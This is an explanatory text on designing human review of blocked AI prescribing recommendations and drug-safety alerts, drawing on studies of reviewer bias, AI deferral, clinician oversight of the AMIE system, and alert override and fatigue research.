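Requiring two reviewers to agree before lifting a block catches more dangerous recommendations, but it also upholds more false blocks. Suppose each reviewer would wrongly lift 20% of correct blocks and wrongly uphold 10% of false ones. If their mistakes are independent, the two together would lift only 4% of correct blocks but uphold 19% of false ones.

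The earlier formula for the value of review shows when this trade is worthwhile. In this example, 5% of the blocked recommendations are harmful, and the losses are 1 for each review, 1 for each needless delay and 20 for each needed treatment lost. If the harm is 100, one reviewer is just worth having, because review prevents harm worth 4.0 and brings losses of 3.85. A second reviewer raises the harm prevented to 4.8 but the losses to 6.56, so the hospital would do better with one. Adding a second is worthwhile only when the harm exceeds about 340.

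Even that is optimistic, because clinicians' mistakes are rarely independent in practice. If the second clinician simply trusts the first, the second review takes staff time without adding a check. Two-person approval is best kept for cases where the potential harm is severe and irreversible and the patient can safely wait.

An on-call senior clinician or a specialist can settle questions that a pharmacist cannot, such as whether a different antibiotic would treat this patient's pneumonia well enough. ClinGuard's "escalate" verdict allows for such cases. But senior staff are scarce and may be operating or asleep when the request arrives, so sending them every block would delay the cases that need them most.

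If nobody may lift a block, the hospital saves review time and nobody can pressure a reviewer. Some hospitals go further and remove an option from the ordering screen. *Economic impact of clinical decision support interventions based on electronic health records* describes three studies of this approach, and all three found fewer laboratory tests and lower spending. The results don't show that every patient got the tests they needed. An absolute block is suitable only for an order with no legitimate use, such as injecting the cancer drug vincristine into the spinal fluid, which is usually fatal. It would be wrong for prescribing warfarin with trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, since some patients need both.

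### Independence, competence and power to refuse

The person who wanted the treatment should explain why, but should not lift a block against serious harm alone. When an AI proposes the treatment, it is less clear who that person is. The ward doctor did not propose the antibiotic, but may have decided to sign the order before the block appeared. The reviewer should also be independent of the rule that triggered the block, because a pharmacist who wrote it may be too quick to defend it, as a doctor may be with a prescription.

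The reviewer must understand the risks of both lifting and upholding the block. In the warfarin case, these are bleeding and untreated pneumonia. A pharmacist who knows only the bleeding risk well should phone an infection specialist before upholding the block.

Even a qualified reviewer may find it hard to refuse to lift a block. Becker's Hospital Review's *13 ways to address disrespectful behaviors in healthcare* reports that ISMP surveyed 1,047 healthcare workers in 2021, mostly nurses and pharmacists. Nearly half (47%) had felt pressured to accept an order, dispense a product or give a drug despite safety concerns, according to ECRI's *Survey Suggests Disrespectful Behaviors Persist in Healthcare*. About half had asked colleagues to help interpret an order or check its safety so that they could avoid a particular prescriber. People with bad experiences may have been more likely to respond,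 so these figures may overstate how common the pressure is.

Even polite pressure can lead a reviewer to lift a block. ISMP warns in *Staffers often dismissed when they voice safety concerns* that staff often drop a concern too quickly when a competent colleague offers an explanation. A pharmacist may accept "we do this all the time" from an experienced doctor without checking the INR. The hospital should give the reviewer time to check the explanation. It should also make a refusal stand until a named senior reconsiders it, so that the prescriber cannot seek out a more agreeable pharmacist.

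### When nobody answers in time

Every block needs a time limit and a plan for what happens when the limit expires. The hospital can set the limit by working backward from the latest safe time to start treatment. If a patient needs an antibiotic within two hours and the pharmacy takes 45 minutes to prepare and deliver it, 75 minutes remain for the decision. If the on-call senior, as backup, may need 30 of those minutes, the pharmacist has 45 minutes to decide before the case passes to the senior.

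Withholding a drug is the safe default when the patient can wait and the drug could do lasting harm. For example, a patient with arthritis can safely wait until morning while someone checks a daily methotrexate order. But delay is dangerous when the illness will do harm sooner than the drug would, as with the woman's pneumonia.

If both choices are dangerous, the default should be another treatment. Staff can also overlook a blocked draft because there is no order to show that the patient is waiting. The software should therefore keep alerting the ward doctor until someone decides.

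An emergency release lets the treating clinician start treatment before the reviewer has assessed the case. In the warfarin case, the ward doctor would select a permitted reason, such as suspected severe Pneumocystis pneumonia, and release only the doses due before morning. The software would alert the pharmacist immediately and require an INR test. The pharmacist would review the case before the release expired, and either continue the treatment or help the doctor change it. Without an expiry time, 21 days of treatment could go ahead without review.

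Automated dispensing cabinets, which store drugs on hospital wards, already have a similar override. A nurse can use it to take out a drug before a pharmacist has verified the order. *Benefits and challenges associated with implementation and ongoing use*, a review of research on these cabinets, describes frequent overrides in non-urgent cases. Possible causes include unclear rules, poor training and queues at the cabinet. One suggested remedy is to allow overrides only for specified clinical reasons.

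The Pennsylvania Patient Safety Advisory analyzed 583 reports of errors involving overrides of medication technology. More than 75% of the errors reached the patient, and two reports (0.3%) described harm. The analysis excluded clinically justified overrides, and the reports cover only errors that someone noticed, so they can't be used to estimate how often an emergency release goes wrong. They are still a reason to review every one.

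### Where the patient's wishes enter

A competent patient can refuse a treatment whatever the reviewer decides, but cannot oblige clinicians to give one they consider unsafe. Within those limits, the patient's priorities should influence the decision. Rose, Clemens and colleagues (2026), in *Development of a hybrid artificial intelligence framework for pharmacotherapy optimization*, propose that decision-support systems record which side effects a patient would accept and whether they are willing to undergo monitoring. Clinicians would keep full authority to accept, change or reject the AI's advice. Rose and colleagues have not yet tested this design on patients.

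In the warfarin case, the ward doctor should ask the woman about both risks while the pharmacist reviews the order. If she refuses repeated blood tests, the plan to give both drugs with close monitoring becomes much less safe, and the pharmacist needs to know. If she is too ill to answer, the doctor should ask whoever can speak for her. The first dose should not wait for that conversation unless she has already refused the treatment.

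### Matching the reviewer to the case

The table proposes who may lift a block based on how severe the possible harm is, how easily clinicians could reverse it, and how urgently the patient needs treatment. These assignments follow from the evidence and reasoning above, but each hospital would have to adapt them to its own staff. Every example involves warfarin and trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole.

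| Possible harm from the drug | Can treatment wait? | Who may lift the block | If nobody answers in time | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor and easily reversed | Either | Treating clinician; a flag is usually enough | Treatment goes ahead | Renewing both drugs for a patient with months of stable INR results |
| Serious, but treatable if caught early | Yes | Pharmacist | Withhold until someone decides | A mild urinary infection that another antibiotic could treat |
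| Serious, but slow to develop and detectable | No | Pharmacist, then the on-call senior | Ward doctor releases the first doses and orders an INR test | The woman with suspected pneumonia, a safe INR and no bleeding |
| Severe and immediate | No | On-call senior, with a pharmacist's advice | Keep the block and start another treatment | The same woman with a very high INR and blood in her stool |
| Severe and irreversible | Yes | Specialist and a second clinician, who must agree | Withhold until both decide | Planned preventive treatment after a recent brain hemorrhage |
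| Severe, with no legitimate use for the order | Either | Nobody | Keep the block and choose another treatment | None, because some patients need both drugs |

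## What the reviewer should be shown, and in what order

When the pharmacist opens the warfarin case, the software could show her the AI's draft order, the rule that blocked it, the patient's record, or all three at once. It could also ask for her opinion first. These choices can change her decision even if the patient's condition stays the same. The most useful experiments come from similar tasks, such as clinicians using AI during a consultation, people learning that a model is unsure, and physicians approving an AI-written draft.

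### Information or a recommendation

The Shared CAIRE project tested several kinds of AI support on clinicians from the UK's National Health Service. *Avoiding the AI ‘Off-Switch’* (Lawton, Porter and Habli, 2025) describes simulated consultations in which 21 clinicians each saw three patients, played by actors. The diabetes doctors had to decide whether to start insulin, and the obstetric doctors whether to advise a caesarean section. The AI tool was a mock-up that gave answers the researchers had written in advance. In each specialty, its advice followed clinical guidance in one scenario, contradicted it in another, and oversimplified an ambiguous case in the third.

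The researchers compared a consultation without AI with five forms of support:

- a recommendation alone
- relevant information, such as risk figures, with no recommendation
- the same kind of information plus a recommendation
- a decision that the AI and the patient had already agreed in a conversation, which the clinician could sign off or replace by seeing the patient
- the transcript of such a conversation with a recommendation, which the clinician read before seeing the patient

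Clinicians generally preferred information without a recommendation. They liked having exact risk figures, which few of them remember, but wanted to know where the figures came from. Some found the transcripts too long to search during a consultation.

The tool's recommendations also unsettled some doctors. When it advised a vaginal birth against clinical guidance, one doctor said it "made me second guess myself quite a lot." Another felt "slightly under pressure" to start insulin and would otherwise probably have continued with lifestyle changes. But the tool's advice on insulin agreed with the guidance, so the pressure may have improved that decision, and discomfort alone doesn't show that a screen is badly designed.

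The sign-off arrangement most resembles reviewing a blocked recommendation, because the clinician had to approve or reject a decision made elsewhere. Every clinician who tried it chose to see the patient, and one said they needed more information before deciding. Some might have signed off in a busy clinic, but the result suggests that a reviewer needs a quick way to reach the patient or the treating doctor.

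Shared CAIRE is better evidence about what clinicians like than about what helps them decide well. Each clinician tried only three of the six arrangements, so many never compared the favorite with its closest rivals. Of the outside clinicians who reviewed transcripts, 73% agreed with the outcome, but Lawton and colleagues report that figure for all six arrangements combined. Their advice to avoid recommendations is based partly on the legal risk to clinicians, and they would reconsider it if product liability law changed.

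The pharmacist has to see the recommendation at some point, because she decides whether it goes ahead, but she can look at the patient's information first.

### Judging the case before seeing the AI's answer

*Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2021) reports an early experiment on withheld answers. In it, 198 people recruited online judged whether photographs from automatic cameras in the Serengeti contained an animal. A model had deferred on all of these photographs because its confidence was too low. Each person judged 80 photographs, 20 in each of four conditions: no message about the model, a message that the model had deferred, the model's prediction, or both the message and the prediction.

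People were right 58.4% of the time with no message and 61.9% when told only that the model had deferred. Bondi and colleagues suggest that people took the message as a sign that a photograph was difficult and concentrated harder. Showing a prediction lowered accuracy, which averaged 57.8% in the two conditions with a prediction and 60.2% in the two without.

The researchers chose the photographs so that the model was right about half of them. Compared with no message, a correct prediction raised accuracy by 5.1 percentage points, while a wrong one lowered it by 8.7 points. People already did better on the photographs the model got right, which left less room for a correct prediction to help. They also followed predictions more often when they were less sure of their own answer.

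Bondi and colleagues warned that the pattern was unlikely to hold for every task or level of expertise, and it held only partly in medicine. In the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues described earlier, clinicians missed more treatments when the system withheld wrong predictions than without AI, but withholding them prevented most of the increase in overtreatment. When a treatment was unnecessary, clinicians gave it 40% of the time without AI, 55% when they saw wrong predictions, and 41% when the system withheld them.

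In the photograph experiment, people saw either the model's whole answer or none of it, while in the clinical experiment, clinicians saw scores for some diagnoses and a deferral message for others. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that the visible diagnoses may have come to mind more easily. Missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used decision support in practice and by 2 points among those who had. The study was too small to test that difference properly, and the group that had used decision support also included more physicians and older clinicians.

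Requiring the reviewer to give an answer on every point may not be enough. The clinicians in this study had to rate the likelihood of every diagnosis, including those the system had withheld, and they still undertreated. They had read the case before seeing the AI's output, but they recorded their own assessment only afterwards.

A better order is for the pharmacist to record a provisional answer before she sees the AI's proposal. Neither experiment tested this, so the support is indirect. Still, she would make at least one judgment without the proposal's influence, and anyone checking later could see whether the AI changed her mind. This order may also protect her legally, since mock jurors were more lenient toward a radiologist who read a scan both before and after seeing the AI's result. But it would take extra time, and she might defend her first answer. Asking her only to choose from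 a few options and give a one-line reason would keep both problems small.

### Approving a finished draft

Google has tested a workflow in which a physician reviews an AI system's complete draft. The system, AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer), uses a language model to interview patients by text. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes a "guardrailed" version that may not give a patient individual medical advice. A separate component checks each reply for a diagnosis or treatment recommendation before it is sent, and rewrites it if necessary. After the interview, the system drafts a clinical note and a message to the patient with a diagnosis and next steps. The patient receives the message only if a physician approves it.

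The physician works from a screen called the "clinician cockpit," which Google designed with ten physicians. The interview transcript is on the left, the note is in the middle and the draft message is on the right. The note separates what the patient reported, the measured findings, the assessment and the plan. The physician can edit the note and the message, then either send the message or arrange a follow-up consultation.

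The study used 60 invented cases with patient actors. A group of early-career primary care physicians and a mixed group of nurse practitioners and physician assistants handled the same cases under the same ban on giving advice. Twenty physicians with more experience then reviewed the drafts without knowing whether a person or the AI had written them.

| Who wrote the draft | Messages approved, with or without edits | Leading diagnosis correct |
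|---|---|---|
| Guardrailed AMIE | 93.3% | 81.7% |
| Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | 93.3% | 63.3% |
| Early-career physicians | 80.0% | 53.3% |

The reviewers approved the same share of messages from the first two groups, although AMIE's leading diagnosis was right much more often. A message can recommend sensible next steps even if its first diagnosis is wrong, so some of these approvals may have been sound. But a high approval rate doesn't show that reviewers are catching mistakes.

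Independent physicians judged that the reviewers' edits to AMIE's drafts improved the diagnoses in about 7% of cases and made them worse in 21.7%. They also judged that the reviewer had not edited the message appropriately in 43.3% of cases. Good drafts leave less room for improvement, and the reviewers had no special training for the task. The reviewers did consistently correct details that AMIE had invented.

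It isn't clear whether the screen caused the poor edits. Reviewers could see the draft from the start, and Vedadi and colleagues did not compare this with asking reviewers for their opinion before showing them the draft. The reviewers and the independent physicians may also have disagreed about good care.

Reviewing a case took about 40% less physician time than a full text consultation had taken in an earlier study. But AMIE's notes were longer than the clinicians', and reviewers spent effort shortening them. In interviews, reviewers said they needed more flexible ways to contact the patient or escalate the case. The cockpit's two choices, send or follow up, may have led them to approve messages they would otherwise have questioned.

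*Exploring the feasibility of conversational diagnostic AI in a real-world clinical study* (Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam, 2026) describes Google's later study of real patients, conducted with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Google Research's *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care*, which announces a larger trial with the healthcare provider Included Health, reports that one safety measure in the Boston study was how often a human supervisor interrupted because of a safety concern. Interruptions are useful evidence about the AI's behavior with patients, but they don't measure how well a physician finds errors in a finished draft.

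### Reasons and uncertainty

An explanation can help a reviewer find a mistake or make the mistake more convincing. In one note, AMIE left out a patient's pain in the upper right abdomen, then listed the absence of that pain as a reason gallbladder inflammation was less likely. The reasoning fit the facts in the note, so a reviewer could discover the omission only by checking the transcript.

An explanation should be short, and each fact in it should link to the original entry in the record. The clinicians in Shared CAIRE similarly wanted to see the guideline or study behind each figure. AMIE's reviewers often deleted its justification for the diagnoses to shorten the note, which suggests that reviewers don't need long arguments. An explanation should be judged by whether it helps reviewers lift more false blocks and uphold more correct ones, not by whether it increases trust, because more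 trust is harmful when the recommendation is wrong.

The same applies to the reason for the block. *Modulators Influencing Medication Alert Acceptance*, a review of 60 articles, found that clinicians follow alerts more often when the alerts stand out visually and show how severe the danger is. In one study of 50,788 drug-interaction alerts, better display was associated with 4.75 times the odds of acceptance. But acceptance in these studies means changing or cancelling the order, which is the wrong response to a mistaken block. A large red warning would probably make the pharmacist more likely to uphold the warfarin block whether or not it was right. Using one for every block would also add to alert fatigue.

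Showing patient data on the screen may help less than expected. The review found that clinicians accepted alerts more readily when the alerts took the patient's circumstances into account, but results for laboratory values were contradictory. In one randomized trial, clinicians were less likely to follow alerts that displayed potassium levels associated with hyperkalemia (dangerously high blood potassium).

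The pharmacist needs to see both the recommendation and the reason it was blocked. If she sees only the reason, the bleeding risk is obvious and the pneumonia is easy to overlook. She would have to work out what is wrong with the recommendation if it were shown alone. The two should have equal space and similar wording so that the presentation doesn't favor either decision.

A list of missing facts is more useful to the pharmacist than the AI's confidence as a percentage. An entry such as "Pneumocystis test result pending" gives her something to ask about. AI systems often assign high confidence to wrong answers, as the brain-scan audits showed, and Bondi and colleagues found that people rely on a model most when they are unsure themselves. The percentage would therefore influence the pharmacist most when she was least able to check it.

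### AI as a second opinion

If the pharmacist is still unsure, she might describe the case to another AI system and ask whether it agrees. Its answer is likely to depend on what she has already told it. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) tested 21 configurations of eight language models on 61 published cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They gave each model the case alone, then the case with a clinician's diagnoses and proposed next steps, and an instruction to do its own analysis.

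When the models saw only the case, 20.3% of their answers shared at least three next steps with the clinician's. After the models saw an expert's reasoning, 53.8% did. Seeing the expert's reasoning also made them 20.4 percentage points more likely to include the correct diagnosis, though some of that gain probably came from copying, since the expert's list contained the correct diagnosis.

Misleading reasoning lowered the same measure by 5.4 points on average, and by 29.8 points for GPT-4o. The models also repeated harmful suggestions. Over 20 runs of each case, GPT-4o repeated 77.8% of the potentially fatal suggestions at least once, compared with 11.1% for Gemini 3 Pro on its high reasoning setting. Newer models have since come out, so a hospital should repeat the test on the model it uses.

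Copying makes agreement much less informative. Suppose a doctor and an AI system each make the right choice between lifting and upholding a block 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. When they agree, they are right 94% of the time:

(0.8 × 0.8) / (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2) = 0.94

Now suppose the AI copies the doctor's answer half the time and otherwise decides independently. It then agrees with the doctor in 90% of the cases where the doctor is right and 60% of those where the doctor is wrong. When they agree, they are right only 86% of the time:

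(0.8 × 0.9) / (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.6) = 0.86

The AI also catches fewer of the doctor's mistakes. The doctor is wrong in 20 of 100 cases. An independent AI would disagree with the doctor in 16 of these, while the AI that copies the doctor half the time would disagree in only 8.

A reviewer can't reliably test a recommendation by arguing with the model. When Lopez and colleagues gave GPT-4o a plausible argument for a wrong diagnosis, it abandoned the correct one 97% of the time. Versions of GPT-5 with reasoning switched on did so only 6% to 7% of the time, but they also accepted a valid correction in only about 27% of cases. Whether a model keeps or changes its answer may therefore reflect a general tendency to resist or agree rather than the merits of the reviewer's argument.

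The simplest remedy is to get the AI's answer before anyone gives it an opinion. The software can run the second model as soon as the block occurs, giving it the test results and symptoms but not the doctor's diagnosis and plan. The software should save the answer and hide it until the pharmacist has recorded her own.

If the model has already seen a clinician's opinion, telling it that the clinician is unsure helps. Lopez and colleagues tested three prompts that described the clinician as unsure, inexperienced or both. On average, these prompts cut the share of moderately harmful suggestions that models repeated in most runs from 24.2% to 1.2%. The prompts did not reliably stop GPT-5 from repeating the most dangerous suggestions, so a prompt can't replace an independent first answer.

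The same concern applies to the prescribing assistant in the warfarin case. If it read the ward doctor's note about suspected Pneumocystis pneumonia before drafting the order, its proposal adds little support for that diagnosis, and the pharmacist should not count the doctor and the assistant as two independent opinions.

### A sample screen for the warfarin case

The pharmacist sees the first five items on this screen and gives a provisional answer before the software shows the rest. The test values and times are invented.

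| What the pharmacist sees | Why it is there |
|---|---|
| **1. The question.** "Should this patient start intravenous trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole tonight while taking warfarin? 45 minutes left before the case passes to the on-call senior." | The wording names the decision without showing that an AI proposed the drug or that a rule blocked it. The time limit shows how long she has to check. |
| **2. Bleeding risk.** "Mechanical heart valve. INR 2.8 at 18:10, target 2.5 to 3.5. No bleeding reported." | The INR and any bleeding largely determine whether the block is right. The time shows whether the result is recent. |
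| **3. Risk of delay.** "Low oxygen, worsening breathlessness, new HIV diagnosis. Pneumocystis pneumonia strongly suspected; test result pending." | The rule had no access to the reason for treatment. The pending test is a specific uncertainty that she can ask about. |
| **4. Other treatments.** "Pentamidine, or primaquine with clindamycin. Enzyme test for primaquine: not done. Allergies: none known. Kidney function and potassium: normal." | If she upholds the block, the patient still needs treatment. Allergies, kidney function and potassium also affect whether the proposed antibiotic is safe and at what dose. |
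| **5. Her provisional answer.** Lift, lift with conditions, uphold, or need more information, with a one-line reason. | This records her judgment before the AI's proposal can influence it. |
| **6. The draft order and the reason for the block, side by side.** | She can compare the case for each. Equal space and plain type avoid the pull of a prominent warning. |
| **7. The origin of the draft.** "Written by the prescribing assistant after reading the ward doctor's note." | As Lopez and colleagues found, AI advice moves toward what a clinician has already written. |
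| **8. Links to the record entries, the treatment guideline and the evidence for the rule.** | She can check a doubtful fact at its source. Clinicians in Shared CAIRE asked where figures came from, but long text made their work harder. |
| **9. Her final decision.** The same choices as before, with INR tests and a warfarin dose review as possible conditions, and buttons to call the ward doctor or the on-call senior. | AMIE's reviewers found two choices too restrictive, and clinicians in Shared CAIRE wanted to see the patient before approving a decision. |

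The screen leaves out the assistant's confidence score and the full text of its reasoning. It also leaves out a second AI opinion, because the main uncertainties here are the pending test and the patient's condition, which a call to the ward doctor can better resolve.

If the ward doctor has already used the emergency release, the first question should change to "Should treatment continue after the doses released for tonight?" The pharmacist would then be deciding about the remaining days of treatment, when the bleeding risk is higher, and the screen should show when the next INR test is due.

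## What clinicians do with drug-safety alerts

The sample screen helps only if the pharmacist reads it carefully every time, and research on drug alerts gives some reason to doubt that she will. Doctors can override most of these alerts with a click or a short reason, and often do.

### How often prescribers override alerts

Nanji and colleagues studied 157,483 alerts on about two million outpatient drug orders from 2009 to 2011. Prescribers overrode 82,889 of the alerts (52.6%). The researchers compared 600 of the overrides with the patients' charts and judged 53% appropriate on average. The table gives the main types of alert, with figures from *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a 2020 review by Poly, Islam and colleagues.

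| What the alert warned about | Share of alerts that prescribers overrode | Share of those overrides that reviewers judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| A recorded allergy | 77.4% | 92% |
| Two drugs that interact | 60.2% | 12% |
| A duplicate of another drug | 28.6% | 82% |
| The patient's age | 79.0% | 39% |
| The patient's kidney function | 78.0% | 12% |
| A drug outside the preferred list | 85.0% | 57% |

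Prescribers overrode allergy and kidney alerts at almost the same rate, but reviewers approved of nearly all the allergy overrides and very few of the kidney ones. Prescribers often override an allergy alert because the patient has already taken the drug without trouble. Overriding a kidney alert can leave a patient on a dose their kidneys can't clear.

The 12% figure for interactions is less certain than it looks. In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, Slight, Seger and colleagues (2013) studied interaction alerts from the same three years at primary care practices linked to two Harvard hospitals. They judged 68.2% of the overrides appropriate, even though they had sampled only the 62 prescribers with the highest override rates. Several of the researchers worked on both studies. The large gap between the two figures suggests that the result depends heavily on the choice of cases and criteria.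 Poly and colleagues report excellent agreement between reviewers within each study, but that shows only that the reviewers applied the criteria consistently. The criteria could still be too strict or too lenient.

The pattern for kidney alerts was similar in hospital. Nanji, Seger and colleagues (2017), in *Medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides in inpatients*, found that prescribers at a 793-bed teaching hospital overrode 73.3% of allergy, interaction and duplicate-drug alerts. Reviewers judged about 60% of all overrides appropriate, but only 2.2% of overrides of kidney alerts and 26.4% of overrides of age alerts. The hospital had written its own software, so the figures may not apply to commercial systems.

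In the 23 studies reviewed by Poly and colleagues, clinicians overrode 46.2% to 96.2% of alerts. The share of overrides that were appropriate ranged from 0% to 84% for interaction alerts and from 12% to 87.5% for kidney alerts, and was 83% or higher for allergy alerts. The 0% comes from a study with only 15 interaction overrides. Prescribers had explained all 15 by calling the warning inaccurate, and they were wrong each time.

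O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025), in *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, reviewed 44 studies of interaction alerts and calculated a pooled override rate of 79.8% (95% confidence interval 73.0% to 86.7%). Rates in individual studies ranged from 55.4% to 95.7%, so a single hospital could easily fall outside the interval, which describes only uncertainty about the average. The share of overrides that were inappropriate ranged from 3.2% to over 90%, so the average override rate is a poor measure of safety.

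Prescribers don't reliably heed alerts, even for the most dangerous drug combinations. *High-priority drug-drug interaction clinical decision support overrides* (Edrees, Amato and colleagues, 2020) included a group of interactions that had previously been hard stops but that prescribers could override in the new system. They overrode these alerts 193 times, or 87% of the time, and reviewers judged only one of those overrides appropriate.

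The same study's overall appropriateness rate of 45.4% is misleadingly low because the reviewers examined every override in the most dangerous group but only 371 of the 15,125 others. They judged 68.7% of that sample appropriate. The result supports hard stops for a short list of combinations, but not for interaction alerts in general. The treatment delays in the Pennsylvania trial are a reason to check even the short list for patients who need both drugs.

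### Why the override rate says little about safety

A high override rate can mean that clinicians are careless or that the alerts are bad. The two invented hospitals in this table have the same rate for different reasons. A warning is "correct" if following it would have been right for the patient.

| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Correct warnings | 80 | 600 |
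| Correct warnings that prescribers followed | 76 | 90 |
| Correct warnings that prescribers overrode | 4 | 510 |
| Wrong warnings that prescribers followed | 24 | 10 |
| Wrong warnings that prescribers overrode | 896 | 390 |
| **Override rate** | **90%** | **90%** |

Prescribers at Hospital A catch nearly every real danger despite a poor alert system, while those at Hospital B miss 510 dangers despite much better alerts. If both hospitals set a target of halving their override rates, Hospital A could meet it only by removing alerts or by persuading good prescribers to follow bad advice.

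Measuring the share of overrides that are appropriate is an improvement. That share is 99.6% at Hospital A and 43% at Hospital B, but it also depends heavily on the quality of the alerts. Someone at Hospital A who overrode every alert unread would still be right 92% of the time. Similarly, prescribers at one hospital system overrode all 42,195 alerts about kidney function in one year. Reviewers judged 90.5% of a sample of the dose-change overrides appropriate, but prescribers who never followed an alert cannot have been telling good ones from bad.

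The most informative figure is the share of correct warnings that prescribers followed, which is 95% at Hospital A and 15% at Hospital B. Calculating it requires reviewing both followed and overridden alerts, but most studies review only the overrides. Park and colleagues reviewed both in Seoul, where doctors followed 13 of 28 correct warnings, or 46%.

### Harm after an override

In the review by Poly and colleagues, all five studies that compared injuries after appropriate and inappropriate overrides found more after the inappropriate ones. One of the most detailed, by Wong and colleagues, covered 2,448 overrides in six intensive care units at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. Two pharmacists judged whether the overrides were appropriate, and reviewers who did not know their verdicts looked for injuries. There were 16.5 injuries per 100 inappropriate overrides and 2.7 per 100 appropriate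 ones. After adjustment for age, sex and severity of illness, the odds of injury were about six times as high after inappropriate overrides.

The evidence for that ratio is weak. The study found 56 injuries, and the reviewers thought 52 could have had another cause. Thirty-six were a delay in the heart's electrical recovery, visible on a heart tracing, which raises the risk of a dangerous rhythm but often causes no symptoms. One patient, whose tracing was already abnormal on admission, started a drug despite an interaction alert, had a cardiac arrest, and died a few days later. Nobody could establish whether the drug was responsible.

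The injury rates and the total imply that only about a quarter of the 56 injuries followed inappropriate overrides. The rest followed overrides that the pharmacists considered reasonable, because those were far more common.

Edrees and colleagues found a smaller difference. When the patient received the drug, an injury followed 9.4% of inappropriate overrides and 4.3% of appropriate ones. Neither study shows how many injuries prescribers would have prevented by following the alerts. Reviewers call an override inappropriate largely because the drug was risky for that patient, so one would expect more injuries in that group regardless of the alert's effect.

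Controlled studies of drug-interaction alerts have had disappointing results. *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes* (Holbrook, Silva and colleagues, 2025) combined seven randomized trials and one prospective cohort study, with 43,413 patients. Alerts roughly doubled the odds that prescribers changed what they did. The odds of the injuries the alerts were meant to prevent were 14% lower with alerts, but the confidence interval ran from 44% lower to 34% higher, so the studies can't rule out a worthwhile benefit or a modest harm.

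*The impact of drug-drug interaction alerts on drug-drug interactions and patient harms* (Baysari, Li and colleagues) compared five Australian hospitals that introduced electronic records, two with interaction alerts and three without. Pharmacists reviewed more than 2,000 patient charts from before and after the change. The alerts made no significant difference to clinically relevant interactions or patient harm.

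Of the 37,229 potential interactions that the pharmacists found, 200 (0.5%) harmed the patient. If software had warned about them all, about 185 of every 186 warnings would have been for an interaction that did no harm. Some probably did no harm because staff were monitoring the patient, so a warning could still have been useful. But prescribers who see that many warnings that no harm follows have little reason to expect the next one to matter.

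### Alert fatigue and how to measure it

Alert fatigue is a decline in appropriate responses to alerts after exposure to many of them. *Understanding "Alert Fatigue" in Primary Care* (2025), a review of nine studies of general practitioners, reports that doctors complained of getting too many alerts, having conversations with patients interrupted, and lacking time to deal with alerts in short appointments. They also valued alerts as a safety net on busy days, and some doubted themselves after ignoring one. Baysari suggested in an interview for Australian Pharmacist's *Are pop-ups doing more harm than good?* that overriding alerts becomes a habit because it lets clinicians get through their work quickly.

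It is hard to show that receiving more alerts causes prescribers to override them more often. *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* (Cho, Slight and colleagues, 2014) found that prescribers who received more than 20 kidney alerts overrode 90.5% of them, while those who received 20 or fewer overrode 70%. Fatigue would explain this difference, but doctors who treat many patients with kidney disease would also see more of these alerts and might have better reasons to override them. The study's reviewers judged only 29.4% of the sampled overrides appropriate, so good reasons can't be the whole explanation.

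Most research on alert fatigue doesn't measure fatigue. Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, examined 22 systematic reviews and found only one that stated a test for whether fatigue is present. That review used the number of alerts. The others mostly counted alerts, overrides or acceptances, and only three reported whether overrides were appropriate.

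The lack of a test matters because fatigue and poor judgment need different remedies. Ray and colleagues reason that people who have stopped reading alerts should override every type at a similar rate. In the outpatient study by Nanji and colleagues, override rates varied widely by alert type, and interaction alerts had among the most inappropriate overrides but not the highest override rate. Prescribers may have been reading those alerts and underestimating the danger. If so, stating the severity more clearly would help more than cutting the number of alerts, which could remove warnings that patients needed.

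Ray and colleagues propose measuring alert fatigue as a statistically significant and sustained fall in the rate of appropriate responses, compared with an earlier baseline and after controlling for other causes. The baseline separates fatigue from alerts that were bad from the start, and requiring a sustained fall helps to exclude a busy week or season. They based the measure on their reasoning about what fatigue is, and they say it still needs testing.

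One weakness of the definition is that a hospital whose alerts have been poor for years may have no useful baseline, because its clinicians stopped reading the alerts long ago. New staff could provide a baseline if the hospital tracked each person from their first week.

The second problem is that "appropriate responses" include overriding wrong warnings. When most warnings are wrong, the rate of appropriate responses can hide a serious decline in how often doctors follow correct ones. In the Seoul sample, doctors responded appropriately to 353 of the 376 alerts that the panel could judge (94%), although they followed fewer than half of the correct warnings. If they had followed none of the correct warnings, the rate would have fallen only to 90%. A hospital should therefore track responses to correct warnings separately.

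### Changes that improved responses

The best evidence supports showing fewer, more relevant alerts. In a trial, nine Dutch intensive care units switched, in random order, to a system that warned only about drug combinations that are high-risk for intensive care patients. Among 9,887 patients, staff gave 12% fewer high-risk combinations after adjustment for differences between units and patients. According to Healthcare Purchasing News' *Tailored Computerized Decision Support Systems Improve Outcomes for ICU Patients, Study Suggests* (2024), staff also monitored patients better when they could not avoid a risky combination, and patients spent less time in intensive care.

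Only five of the nine units had used interaction alerts before the trial. The other four went from no alerts to a few good ones. The overall result therefore combines the effect of removing bad alerts with the effect of adding good ones. It also shows that a hospital can cut its alerts to a short list without making prescribing less safe.

Some bad alerts have causes that a hospital can find and fix. In the intensive care study in Boston, acetaminophen (paracetamol) was the drug that most often set off an allergy alert. Usually the patient's recorded allergy was to a combination product, such as acetaminophen with the opioid oxycodone, and the acetaminophen was probably not the cause. Other alerts warned that a patient was on two blood thinners when the doctor was switching the patient from one to the other. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*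 describes a way to identify false allergy alerts using notes that the patient has tolerated the drug. This would address one of the most common reasons prescribers give for overriding alerts.

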